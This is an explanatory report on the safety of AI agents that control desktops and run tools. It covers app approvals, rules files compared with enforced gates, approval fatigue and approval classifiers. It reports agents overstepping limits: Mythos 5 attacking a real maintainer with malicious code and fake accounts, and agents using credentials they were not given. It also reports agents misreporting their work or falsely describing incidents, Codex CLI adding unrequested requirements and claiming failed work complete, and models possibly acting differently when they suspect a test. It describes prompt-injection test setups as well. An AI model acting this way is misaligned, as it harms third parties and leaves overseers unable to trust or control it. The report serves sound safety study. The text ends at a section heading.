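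OpenAI announced desktop control for Codex in April, in *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), at first only for the Mac. Windows support followed in late May, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*. Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use, Memories, Chrome Extension* says that OpenAI later extended the feature to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, which the launch had left out. Codex can work in the background on a Mac but takes over the active desktop on Windows, according to Vaughan's *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026). Vaughan also writes that the user must approve every action, but in OpenAI's own guide the user approves each app and is asked again only before some actions.

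The plugin is now also available in the ChatGPT desktop app, where the user can review the list of always-allowed apps. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes an option that lets ChatGPT use any app without a separate decision about each one. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, company administrators can block all apps by default, make exceptions, and forbid saved approvals. On Windows, a rule for an ordinary program identifies it by its verified publisher and product details, because a filename alone is not reliable.

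Anthropic has also changed its module. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for its general work assistant, explains that on macOS 15 or later Claude works in background windows by default, without taking over the user's pointer or keyboard. This is more convenient, but it also makes the user less likely to notice a wrong click. The same page says that the host blocks trading apps by default, whereas the Claude Code documentation puts them in the view-only tier. Under either default, a user can block a trading app by adding it to the module's blocklist.

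### What an app approval covers

The Anthropic help page states, "Computer use has no sandbox between Claude and your applications." A host can sandbox a shell command because the host starts the command and can restrict it from the beginning. But the user's spreadsheet program is already running with its normal access to files and accounts. When the agent clicks in the program, the program acts with that access, and a sandbox around the agent's shell commands doesn't restrict it.

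The approval is also much broader than the task. The `write_cell` tool could change one cell in an open workbook, but approval to use the spreadsheet program can cover every workbook the user has, and the agent could delete a sheet or save over a file. Approval to use the mail program covers sending and deleting mail, although the task needs only one message. The host could ask again before particular actions, but it would first have to work out from a screenshot or the accessibility tree what a click would do.

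An agent that can type in a terminal, the window where users enter shell commands, has shell access whatever limits the host puts on its command tool. When Claude Code asks for approval, it labels terminals and code editors "Equivalent to shell access" and Finder, the Mac's file manager, "Can read or write any file". The click-only tier blocks typing, the most direct way to reach the shell, but many code editors also have buttons that run programs, so the warning is still justified. OpenAI is stricter and bans terminals completely. Neither rule covers everything, since ordinary programs such as spreadsheets can often run scripts too.

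Actions in one app can also affect another. In an example from the Anthropic help page, Claude clicks a link in the mail program and the link opens in Chrome, although the user never approved Chrome. The host can keep the Chrome window out of Claude's view, but it can't stop the link from opening. This could easily happen in the invoice task, because many invoices arrive as links. Claude may even affect an app on the user's denied list through an app the user has allowed.

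Users may find it hard to tell afterwards what the agent changed. Codex has a pane where the user can review changes to a project's files, but OpenAI notes that changes made through desktop apps may not appear there until the app has saved them to disk and the project tracks the file. An email the agent sent from the mail program would not appear there.

For these reasons, Anthropic recommends blocking computer use from accessing banking, healthcare and government apps. It has trained Claude to avoid some actions, such as trading stocks, but advises users not to rely on that training instead of blocking the app.

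### Why structured tools come first

Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend computer use mainly for work that a more specific tool can't do. In Cowork, Claude should first try a connector, which is Anthropic's name for an MCP server with a graphical setup, then a browser, and only then the screen. Claude Code uses a similar order but also puts shell commands ahead of the browser. OpenAI tells Codex users to prefer a dedicated plugin or MCP server for data access and for operations they will repeat.

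According to Anthropic, Claude can fetch Slack messages through a connector in seconds, while using the Slack app on the screen takes much longer and leads to more errors. Using the screen involves more steps, as the C14 example shows. With `write_cell`, the model has to get three arguments right. On the screen, it also has to find the cell, click it, and notice in the next screenshot if it missed.

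A structured tool also makes it clear what a person is approving. OpenAI has released a plugin for Apple's Messages app, and iClarified (2026) reports that by default ChatGPT sends a message only after the user has approved both its text and its recipients. The host can present these for approval because they are separate pieces of data in the request. If the agent used the Messages window instead, its last request might be a click on a button, and the host would have to work out the recipients from the screen. The user can also choose to always allow sending to a particular chat. OpenAI warns that this removes the final review, but the permission applies only to that chat, whereas an app approval would cover the whole program.

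Structured tools aren't safer in every respect. A mail connector with the user's login can often search the entire mailbox without showing anything on the screen. With computer use, the agent has to open messages one at a time, and a user at the desk could see this. A tool that can read only recent invoices would be better than either, but someone would have to build it.

The model makes most of these choices itself. The host decides which tools are available, but if both a mail connector and computer use are on, which one the model tries first depends largely on how the company has trained and instructed it. Claude's tiers make part of that order a fixed limit, so if the model tries to operate a browser through the screen, the host will not let it click.

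### Use on a locked Mac

In May 2026, OpenAI added an option for Codex to operate a locked Mac. The owner can send the task from a phone, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). Previously, a Mac had to stay unlocked for Codex to control it remotely, which heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* describes as insecure because anyone nearby could have used the machine.

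The option is off until the user enables it. Codex then installs an authorization plug-in, a component that Apple lets software makers add to the macOS unlock process. When a task needs an app on the locked Mac, Codex checks that the unlock attempt belongs to a trusted, running computer-use task. If it does, Codex unlocks the Mac for a short time, covers every display and blocks local use. If Codex detects keyboard or pointer input, it locks the Mac again, and automatic unlocking stays off until the owner unlocks the Mac by hand. OpenAI says other apps can't use this mechanism to unlock the computer.

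These measures deal with a person who walks up to the machine. They do little about a misplaced click or an instruction hidden in the invoice email, because both occur inside the trusted task. The owner isn't there to notice, and because the displays are covered, anyone who was there couldn't see what was happening. OpenAI generally advises users to stay present for work that involves accounts, payments or passwords, which is hard to reconcile with starting such work on a locked Mac.

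The owner can still follow the conversation from a phone, since supported Codex conversations appear in the mobile app's Remote tab, according to OpenAI's help page on the new ChatGPT desktop app. But if the owner has already chosen "Always allow" for the mail and spreadsheet programs, Codex won't ask about those apps again, though it may still ask before an action it treats as sensitive. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra also mentions automated review of tool calls and policies that can require approval before consequential actions. Entering one number in a spreadsheet might not trigger any of these checks, so Codex could complete the whole invoice task without asking the owner anything.

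Anthropic limits app approvals more tightly when the user is away. Its Dispatch feature lets a user give Claude tasks from a phone, as long as the computer is awake with the Claude app open. In the coding sessions that Dispatch starts, app approvals expire after 30 minutes, and the host then prompts the user again.

Administrators can prevent staff from enabling locked use, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't stop it on Macs where someone has already turned it on. An employer who introduces this restriction after staff have enabled locked use would have to find those Macs separately or disable computer use altogether.

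### When one host runs another host's module

The Codex module can also work with a host that OpenAI didn't make. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people can message through chat apps, can use Codex to run its tasks. OpenClaw's *Codex Computer Use* explains that OpenClaw installs the module if necessary and checks that its MCP server is available. Codex then handles the tool calls. OpenClaw doesn't perform the clicks itself or bypass Codex's permissions.

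A request for the invoice total would therefore go from a chat message to OpenClaw, then to Codex, the module and the spreadsheet program. On a Mac, OpenClaw tries to start the copy of Codex inside the ChatGPT desktop app, because that app has the macOS permissions. Neither OpenClaw nor the sender needs macOS permission for this.

OpenClaw can also control a Mac through Peekaboo, a separate automation tool, or through cua-driver, an MCP server from TryCua that works with many hosts. The permissions then belong to different software.

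| Route | What performs the action | Which app holds the macOS permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex module | The module's MCP server, called by Codex | The ChatGPT or Codex desktop app |
| Peekaboo | Peekaboo's command-line tool | OpenClaw's own Mac app |
| cua-driver | The driver, called by OpenClaw as an ordinary MCP server | The driver's app |

Withdrawing the ChatGPT app's permissions would stop the first route but not the other two. To end all desktop control, a user would have to know which routes are set up and withdraw each app's permissions.

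Codex and OpenClaw also split approvals. Codex decides which apps and tools the module may use, and OpenClaw decides who may install it. Only an owner or an administrator can run the install command, because installation changes trusted parts of the machine. An owner can also turn on automatic installation. OpenClaw then installs or re-enables the module before a task starts, without a new command, unless Codex's settings have explicitly disabled the module.

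Such settings can stop working when the module changes. Newer versions of the desktop app replace the old module with one whose MCP server has a different name, so a user's existing restriction on `computer-use` would not match the new server. If OpenClaw finds such a restriction, it keeps the old name until someone updates the setting. The old server also offered separate tools such as `list_apps`, while the new one has a tool named `js` that accepts short programs, for example one that lists the apps. A rule based on tool names could distinguish listing apps from clicking on the old server, but not on the new one, where both use `js`. Finer limits would then have to come from the module itself or from a host that examines the program.

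OpenClaw can also accept messages from people other than the owner. If a colleague is allowed to message the agent and asks for the invoice total, the spreadsheet program opens the owner's files. macOS has no information about the colleague and checks only whether the ChatGPT app has permission to control the screen. This is the confused deputy problem again, with more programs between the person and the action. OpenClaw receives the colleague's message, so it is best placed to decide whether the colleague may use the owner's desktop.

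## Does telling the model what not to do limit what it does?

The owner of that desktop could write "open files only when I ask" in the agent's instructions. A user with the invoice task could write "never send email" or "change only column C". The company that makes the host can put such instructions in the system message, also called the system prompt. A programmer can put them in a rules file in the project folder, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, and the host adds the file's text to the model's input. A plugin's author can put them in a skill.

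All of these are instructions, which affect what the agent does only through the model's output. If the model produces a `send_mail` call anyway, the instruction "never send email" won't stop it. An enforced check is code outside the model that examines a request and can refuse it. A spreadsheet server that rejects requests for any cell outside column C will do so even if the model misread the user's rule, lost it, or followed instructions in a stranger's email instead.

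Instructions can express rules that are hard to write as code. For example, "Ask me if two invoices look like duplicates" is a useful rule that no simple filter could apply. Relying on an instruction becomes a problem when the user needs it to prevent real damage.

### A rules file and a gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) reports a test of a rules file alongside an enforced check. Dhuri, an independent researcher, published the hypotheses and analysis code before the test began. The test used four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI (the command-line version of Codex), Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. They worked on small programming projects with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of similar length that contained no checkable rule. Dhuri turned off the permission prompts to measure the effect of the file on its own.

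All of the agents except Gemini CLI also faced four boundaries:

- A service refused a request, while its documentation described an older route marked "do not use".
- The agent's access token didn't work, but a more powerful one lay in a file that the task didn't require.
- Material that the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send its token elsewhere.
- A project file recommended an invented software package that the task didn't need.

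For these tests, the rules file had an extra rule about the boundary being tested, such as a rule never to use a credential that the agent had not been given for the task. At the first three boundaries, Dhuri also placed a gate in front of a mock service. The gate was a filter with no model in it, and it blocked and logged any request on a fixed list of forbidden requests.

Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate in place, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. OpenCode was the agent in all five. The gate blocked every forbidden request, including seven from a single run.

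The difference between three attempts and two is too small to show whether the file helped. Each condition had only 15 runs per boundary, and Dhuri's plan required at least 20 observations for a verdict. Dhuri had also meant to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but an error in the launch script left the gate on for both conditions at those three boundaries. The study therefore can't show how often agents in those conditions would have crossed the boundaries without the gate. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused them in 3 of those.

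One result suggests that a written rule can change behaviour. OpenCode found a powerful token and used it in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, it tried to use such a token once, but the gate stopped the attempt, so none reached the service. Five runs per condition are too few to be sure, but the pattern fits a model that usually follows the rule and occasionally doesn't.

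The file's clearest effect, which Dhuri hadn't intended, was to lower the share of hidden tests that Codex CLI passed in its programming work from 99.0% to 67.7%. The file contained instructions to implement exactly what each task asked, and to require a unique key for any operation that might be retried, such as a payment, so that a repeated request would not take effect twice. Codex CLI added this requirement where the task hadn't asked for it, and the hidden tests, which sent no key, failed. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the work complete although it had passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

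The other three agents had the same file, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Dhuri, who wrote both the file and the tests, accepts that Codex CLI's reading of the file is defensible. Codex CLI did follow a written rule, but it read the rule more broadly than Dhuri had meant. The gate's list had the same effect on every agent.

### Rules that agents ignored or lost

Dhuri's tests used small projects and short tasks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens on people's own machines, using 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 hosts. The researchers classed 158 as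 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define categories, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

The model was a cause in 168 of the reports, and in 56 of those it had failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 38 of those 56, the model ignored the instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it. One agent's explanation afterwards was that it gets focused on a problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules". That explanation is model output, so it's weak evidence of the cause.

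In 28 cases, some of them also among the 38, the instruction was no longer in the model's input. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so hosts replace the earlier parts of a long session with a summary, which may leave out a rule. This is called compaction. For example, a user who has an agent work through a year of invoices might say at the start that the March sheet is final, but by the afternoon the model may no longer receive that sentence. A better model wouldn't solve this. A host could add the rules again after each summary, but the model could still ignore them.

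An agent's own account is often an unreliable way to tell whether it followed the rules. In reports of incidents or attacks that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and made false statements about what had happened in 11%. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the data, the loss was permanent in 40% of cases.

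These figures don't measure how often agents fail, because people post about an agent that deleted their files but rarely about sessions in which it followed instructions. The collection also ends in March 2026, before the release of the newest models.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

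The test conditions were looser than an ordinary user's would be. The model had internet access, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions to find out what models can do. The model also had few explicit prohibitions. Nobody had told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed instructions against social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access.

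AISI then investigated whether clearer information would have stopped the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run in a simulation with no internet access, starting just before the model submitted the code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of its earlier work, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The attack rate didn't fall, and with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, with the same information, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

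An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. But a rule against attacking strangers that fails in 12% of runs is not a safe limit. The researchers note that such limits would often appear in the system prompt or the user's message instead of a summary, and the model might follow them more reliably there.

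Mythos 5 often justified its actions by saying the maintainer was simulated. It commonly cited the project's `CLAUDE.md` file as evidence, but Järviniemi and colleagues reject this because many human programmers use coding assistants. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they had no access to its details. The behaviour points to a general weakness of written rules. A rule against harming real people leaves the model to judge who is real, just as "don't forward anything confidential" leaves it to judge what is confidential.

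### How far training helps

Developers can reply that models are getting better at this, and there is good evidence that training changes behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web digest of Anthropic's findings about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports failure rates on a test of destructive actions: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a stated target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

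| Model | Runs with such an attempt | Main reason the model gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
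| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it did, and they stopped for reasons a user would want, according to their own explanations. OpenAI's models got worse, going from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real ones. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack seemed impractical, so its 0% is less reassuring than it looks. Mythos 5 came after the model that scored 0.8% on the destructive-action test, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another.

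It's also unclear how much of the newer Claude models' improvement comes from training. They considered that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. If they held back because they recognised a test, they might hold back less on a user's computer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. In AISI's replay of the July incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person, while Opus 5.5 never continued it in such situations.

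The rules-file study also partly supports the developers' reply. Attempts were rare even without the file, and Claude Code and Codex CLI made none in 60 runs behind the gate. A clear instruction to a well-trained model may be enough protection against a mistake that a user can easily undo, such as a number in the wrong cell. Sending a confidential document to a stranger is different, because even one failure in a thousand runs is a leak, and an agent that works all day will reach a thousand runs fairly soon.

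Enforced checks can also fail, usually because they don't cover every way to do the same thing. Zhong and colleagues found that host-side failures contributed to 218 of their 290 reports. In 77 of these, the host restricted its own file tools, but the agent could reach the same files through shell commands. Zhong and colleagues propose a filesystem that holds back every change an agent makes, through any command, until the user accepts it. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents using this filesystem noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

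Dhuri acknowledges a similar limit: the gate worked because its author could list the forbidden requests in advance. Dhuri also accidentally left the access keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four, but none misused them. The user who wants the invoice agent never to send email faces the same problem. Removing the `send_mail` tool enforces that rule only if the agent can't open the mail program on the screen and click "Send".

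## Can people judge the requests they are asked to approve?

Before the agent clicks "Send", the host can ask the user for approval. The user can judge cases that no fixed list covers, but the prompt only helps if they read the request, understand it and refuse it when it is harmful.

### What a prompt shows and what an answer covers

In Manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval before it runs most shell commands. The approval prompt shows a short description such as "Run the test suite", the command itself (here `npm test`) and up to four answers. Anthropic's permissions guide explains what each answer does.

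| Answer | What it allows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | This command | Once |
| Yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *` | Any command that starts with `npm test` | All later sessions in the same project |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | This command; an approval classifier reviews later actions | Until the mode changes |
| No | Nothing; the user can give the model a reason | Once |

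The second answer saves an allow rule in a settings file. For file edits, the equivalent approval lasts only until the session ends.

The model writes the description that people see in an approval request, so the description may be wrong. Anthropic keeps such descriptions out of its own approval classifier's input so that the agent can't use them to cause a bad decision, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

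Users can also write rules by hand. An allow rule lets a call run without a prompt, an ask rule always brings up a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. The host checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. For the invoice task, a user could allow `write_cell` and deny `send_mail`. However, allow rules for MCP tools can't be limited to particular arguments, so the `write_cell` rule would cover every workbook and cell the spreadsheet server can change.

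A permission mode sets the default approval rules for a whole session. In `acceptEdits` mode, the agent can edit, move and delete files in the project folder without asking. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a written plan. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the host skips almost all prompts, although deny rules still apply. Anthropic recommends this mode only in a container or virtual machine where the agent can't cause damage.

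Manual mode was Claude Code's default until August 2026, when auto mode replaced it on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's guide to permission modes now lists auto mode as the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic's figures on approvals predate the August change.

### Why a rule for Python allows anything

Suppose the user has the agent write a short Python program that adds up a year of invoices. The user gets tired of the approval prompts and adds the allow rule `Bash(python *)`. Bash is the shell that runs the commands, and the asterisk stands for any text. The host will now run every command that begins with `python` and a space without asking.

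The allow rule permits anything the user's account can run, even though it appears to cover only one tool. A Python program can delete files, send data over the network or start other programs. The host compares the rule with the text of the command, and `python total.py` is the same text whether `total.py` adds up the invoices or uploads them. The agent may also have written that file itself a minute earlier.

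Deny rules don't solve this problem. A rule against `rm`, the shell's command for deleting files, doesn't stop a Python program from deleting them. Anthropic warns that a rule that matches a command's text covers the form the model usually writes, and isn't a security boundary around a program.

The same problem affects Node, which runs JavaScript, and commands that run a project's own scripts. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow rules like these because the commands most able to cause damage would otherwise bypass the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules can't be complete. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

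A prompt to approve a single command can be just as uninformative. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. They found that the user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of file misuse. In 80 of these the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to the files.

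### What the approval rates show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier figure was 93%. Anthropic suggests that many people approve by reflex, which is plausible, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it.

If two requests in a hundred deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer and someone who refuses two at random without reading any will both approve 98%. Most requests in programming work are probably harmless, since they run tests or edit files that the user can restore. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of tool calls made through its public programming interface were irreversible. The estimate relies on a model's classification of calls by many agents, so it doesn't give the correct refusal rate for Claude Code, but it suggests that the correct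 rate is low.

The 97% figure also leaves out people who no longer see prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode. Some of these presumably run inside containers, as Anthropic recommends, but the company doesn't say how many.

Stored rules remove more prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which amount to nearly the same thing. If these are shares of all active users, as the total suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets the agent run almost anything.

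Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used `bypassPermissions` or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure includes people who only stopped the prompts for a command such as `npm test`, so it is less worrying than it sounds.

### The study with 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the command did no harm.

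The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic also compared the testers' decision on each command with the classifier's, and the remaining numbers in this table follow from Anthropic's totals.

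| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this study, a host that used both the classifier and a human reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than with the classifier alone.

The 13.6% figure isn't a reliable estimate of what users catch on their own machines, because the test differed from ordinary use in ways that work in opposite directions. The testers were there to finish a coding exercise and had none of their own files at stake, so they may have read less carefully than a programmer whose own work was in the folder. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them much easier to catch than a request with the wrong workbook handle.

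The drop from 17% to 5% fits the idea that people get tired of prompts or stop noticing them. But Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been hastier than the others from the start.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in these sessions, so the comparison covers only how often they missed dangerous ones. A reviewer who refused every command would be useless but would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands.

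Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, these objections can't account for the whole gap. If programmers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still miss almost half. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that the classifier also let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

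### When people know what to look for

The testers failed to refuse dangerous commands, but they may have been able to recognise them. Some evidence comes from a browser game in which players have about a minute to approve or deny a coding agent's commands, knowing that some are threats. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* reports more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, in which the average player missed one threat in three.

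The players chose to take part, worked against a clock and saw different commands than Anthropic's testers did, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the players caught two thirds of the threats while the testers caught only one in seven, probably because spotting threats was the players' whole task and the testers had other work to do. The players' performance also dropped measurably within the minute, which suggests that attention fades quickly.

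Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which two thirds of them approved. Like `python3 setup.py`, the command looked ordinary but ran malicious code from a file. For `npm run analyze`, that code was on the screen just above the prompt.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people outside the software industry on tasks closer to the invoice example. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

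Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions but still allowed 94.1% of the required ones. The plain descriptions, clear task and small number of prompts probably helped. Sessions lasted minutes, which left little time for fatigue.

Some of the remaining approvals may have been sensible. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts both as overreach because neither was part of the task, but many travellers might welcome the phone call. More worryingly, 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages.

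Another group of 35 set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the unrequested actions came up, they approved 66.8% of them, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked to approve each action. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and the study doesn't establish why they approved more. But the result shows that choosing "ask" postpones the decision, and users may simply approve the action when asked.

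### What programmers report about their own habits

Two surveys from autumn 2026 asked people who work with coding agents how they handle permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while a third said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

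About three quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. This is a reasonable way to prevent accidental damage, but it does little against prompt injection. 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, so some respondents would not have let the invoice task start.

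Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to be more careful when approving their agents' actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type this way. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, which was not a statistically significant difference from the other developers.

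Warnings about risk may not help much either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't mean that knowledge makes people careless, since heavy users may still differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure, and all the answers are self-reports from volunteers. But the result doesn't support the hope that better-informed users will read requests more closely.

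Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving actions without close review more often than other respondents did for six of the seven types of action. The responses therefore don't suggest that people reserve careless approval for unimportant work.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has added or removed, were less likely to let through four kinds of risky action. They may be more careful people, but Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives a reviewer something concrete to check. Most approval prompts don't provide that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a single line with the raw command, and that some ask only whether to allow "this action".

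A raw command is even less useful to people who don't program. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that Claude Code could rely on approval prompts at first because its typical user can read shell commands, and that even these users showed approval fatigue within weeks. The company doesn't expect office workers using Cowork to judge such commands. The person with the invoice is probably one of them. They could judge "Write 418.60 to cell C14 of the March sheet", but not a line of shell code that does the same thing.

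### Plans, milestones and interruptions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan for the invoice task might read "find the March invoice, read the total, enter it in C14". A user could check such a plan at a glance and object if it also included emailing the supplier.

The 39% suggests that people read plans, but not necessarily that they find the dangerous ones. A user who rejects a plan may prefer a different approach, and choosing "No, keep planning" has little downside. Users probably also have good reason to reject plans more often than single commands, because the agent writes plans before anyone has settled the details. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to hide a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic hid a dangerous command among the prompts.

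Approving a plan can also replace dozens of separate prompts, because the first option Claude Code offers is normally to approve the plan and continue in auto mode. Approval changes the permission mode but doesn't restrict the agent to the plan. If the agent reads a malicious email halfway through, its next call may have nothing to do with what the user approved. The user can instead choose to approve each edit separately, but then the repeated prompts return.

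Many programmers prefer something between the two. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 wanted the agent to check in at important milestones. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. However, people may prefer a form of review without being better at it.

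Experienced users often stop approving individual steps and watch the agent instead. In Anthropic's research on autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose over that range, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is the work Claude Code does between the user's messages. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to step in when it matters, not approving everything.

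The rise in interruptions shows that these users haven't stopped supervising, but most interruptions probably aren't safety checks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, which is too late if it has already sent an email.

The remaining proposal is to ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of each action as "already showing strain" and cites Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. If the user with the invoice saw three prompts a day instead of three hundred, they might well read them, but the host would first have to work out which requests needed a person's attention.

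## Can a second model take over the approvals?

An approval classifier, a second model that judges tool calls in place of a person, can do some of this sorting. Claude Code's auto mode sends the classifier every call that isn't clearly routine. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for another way to do the task, and the user usually gets a prompt only after repeated blocks. Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, but it uses a different method to select which calls to check.

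### How auto mode decides

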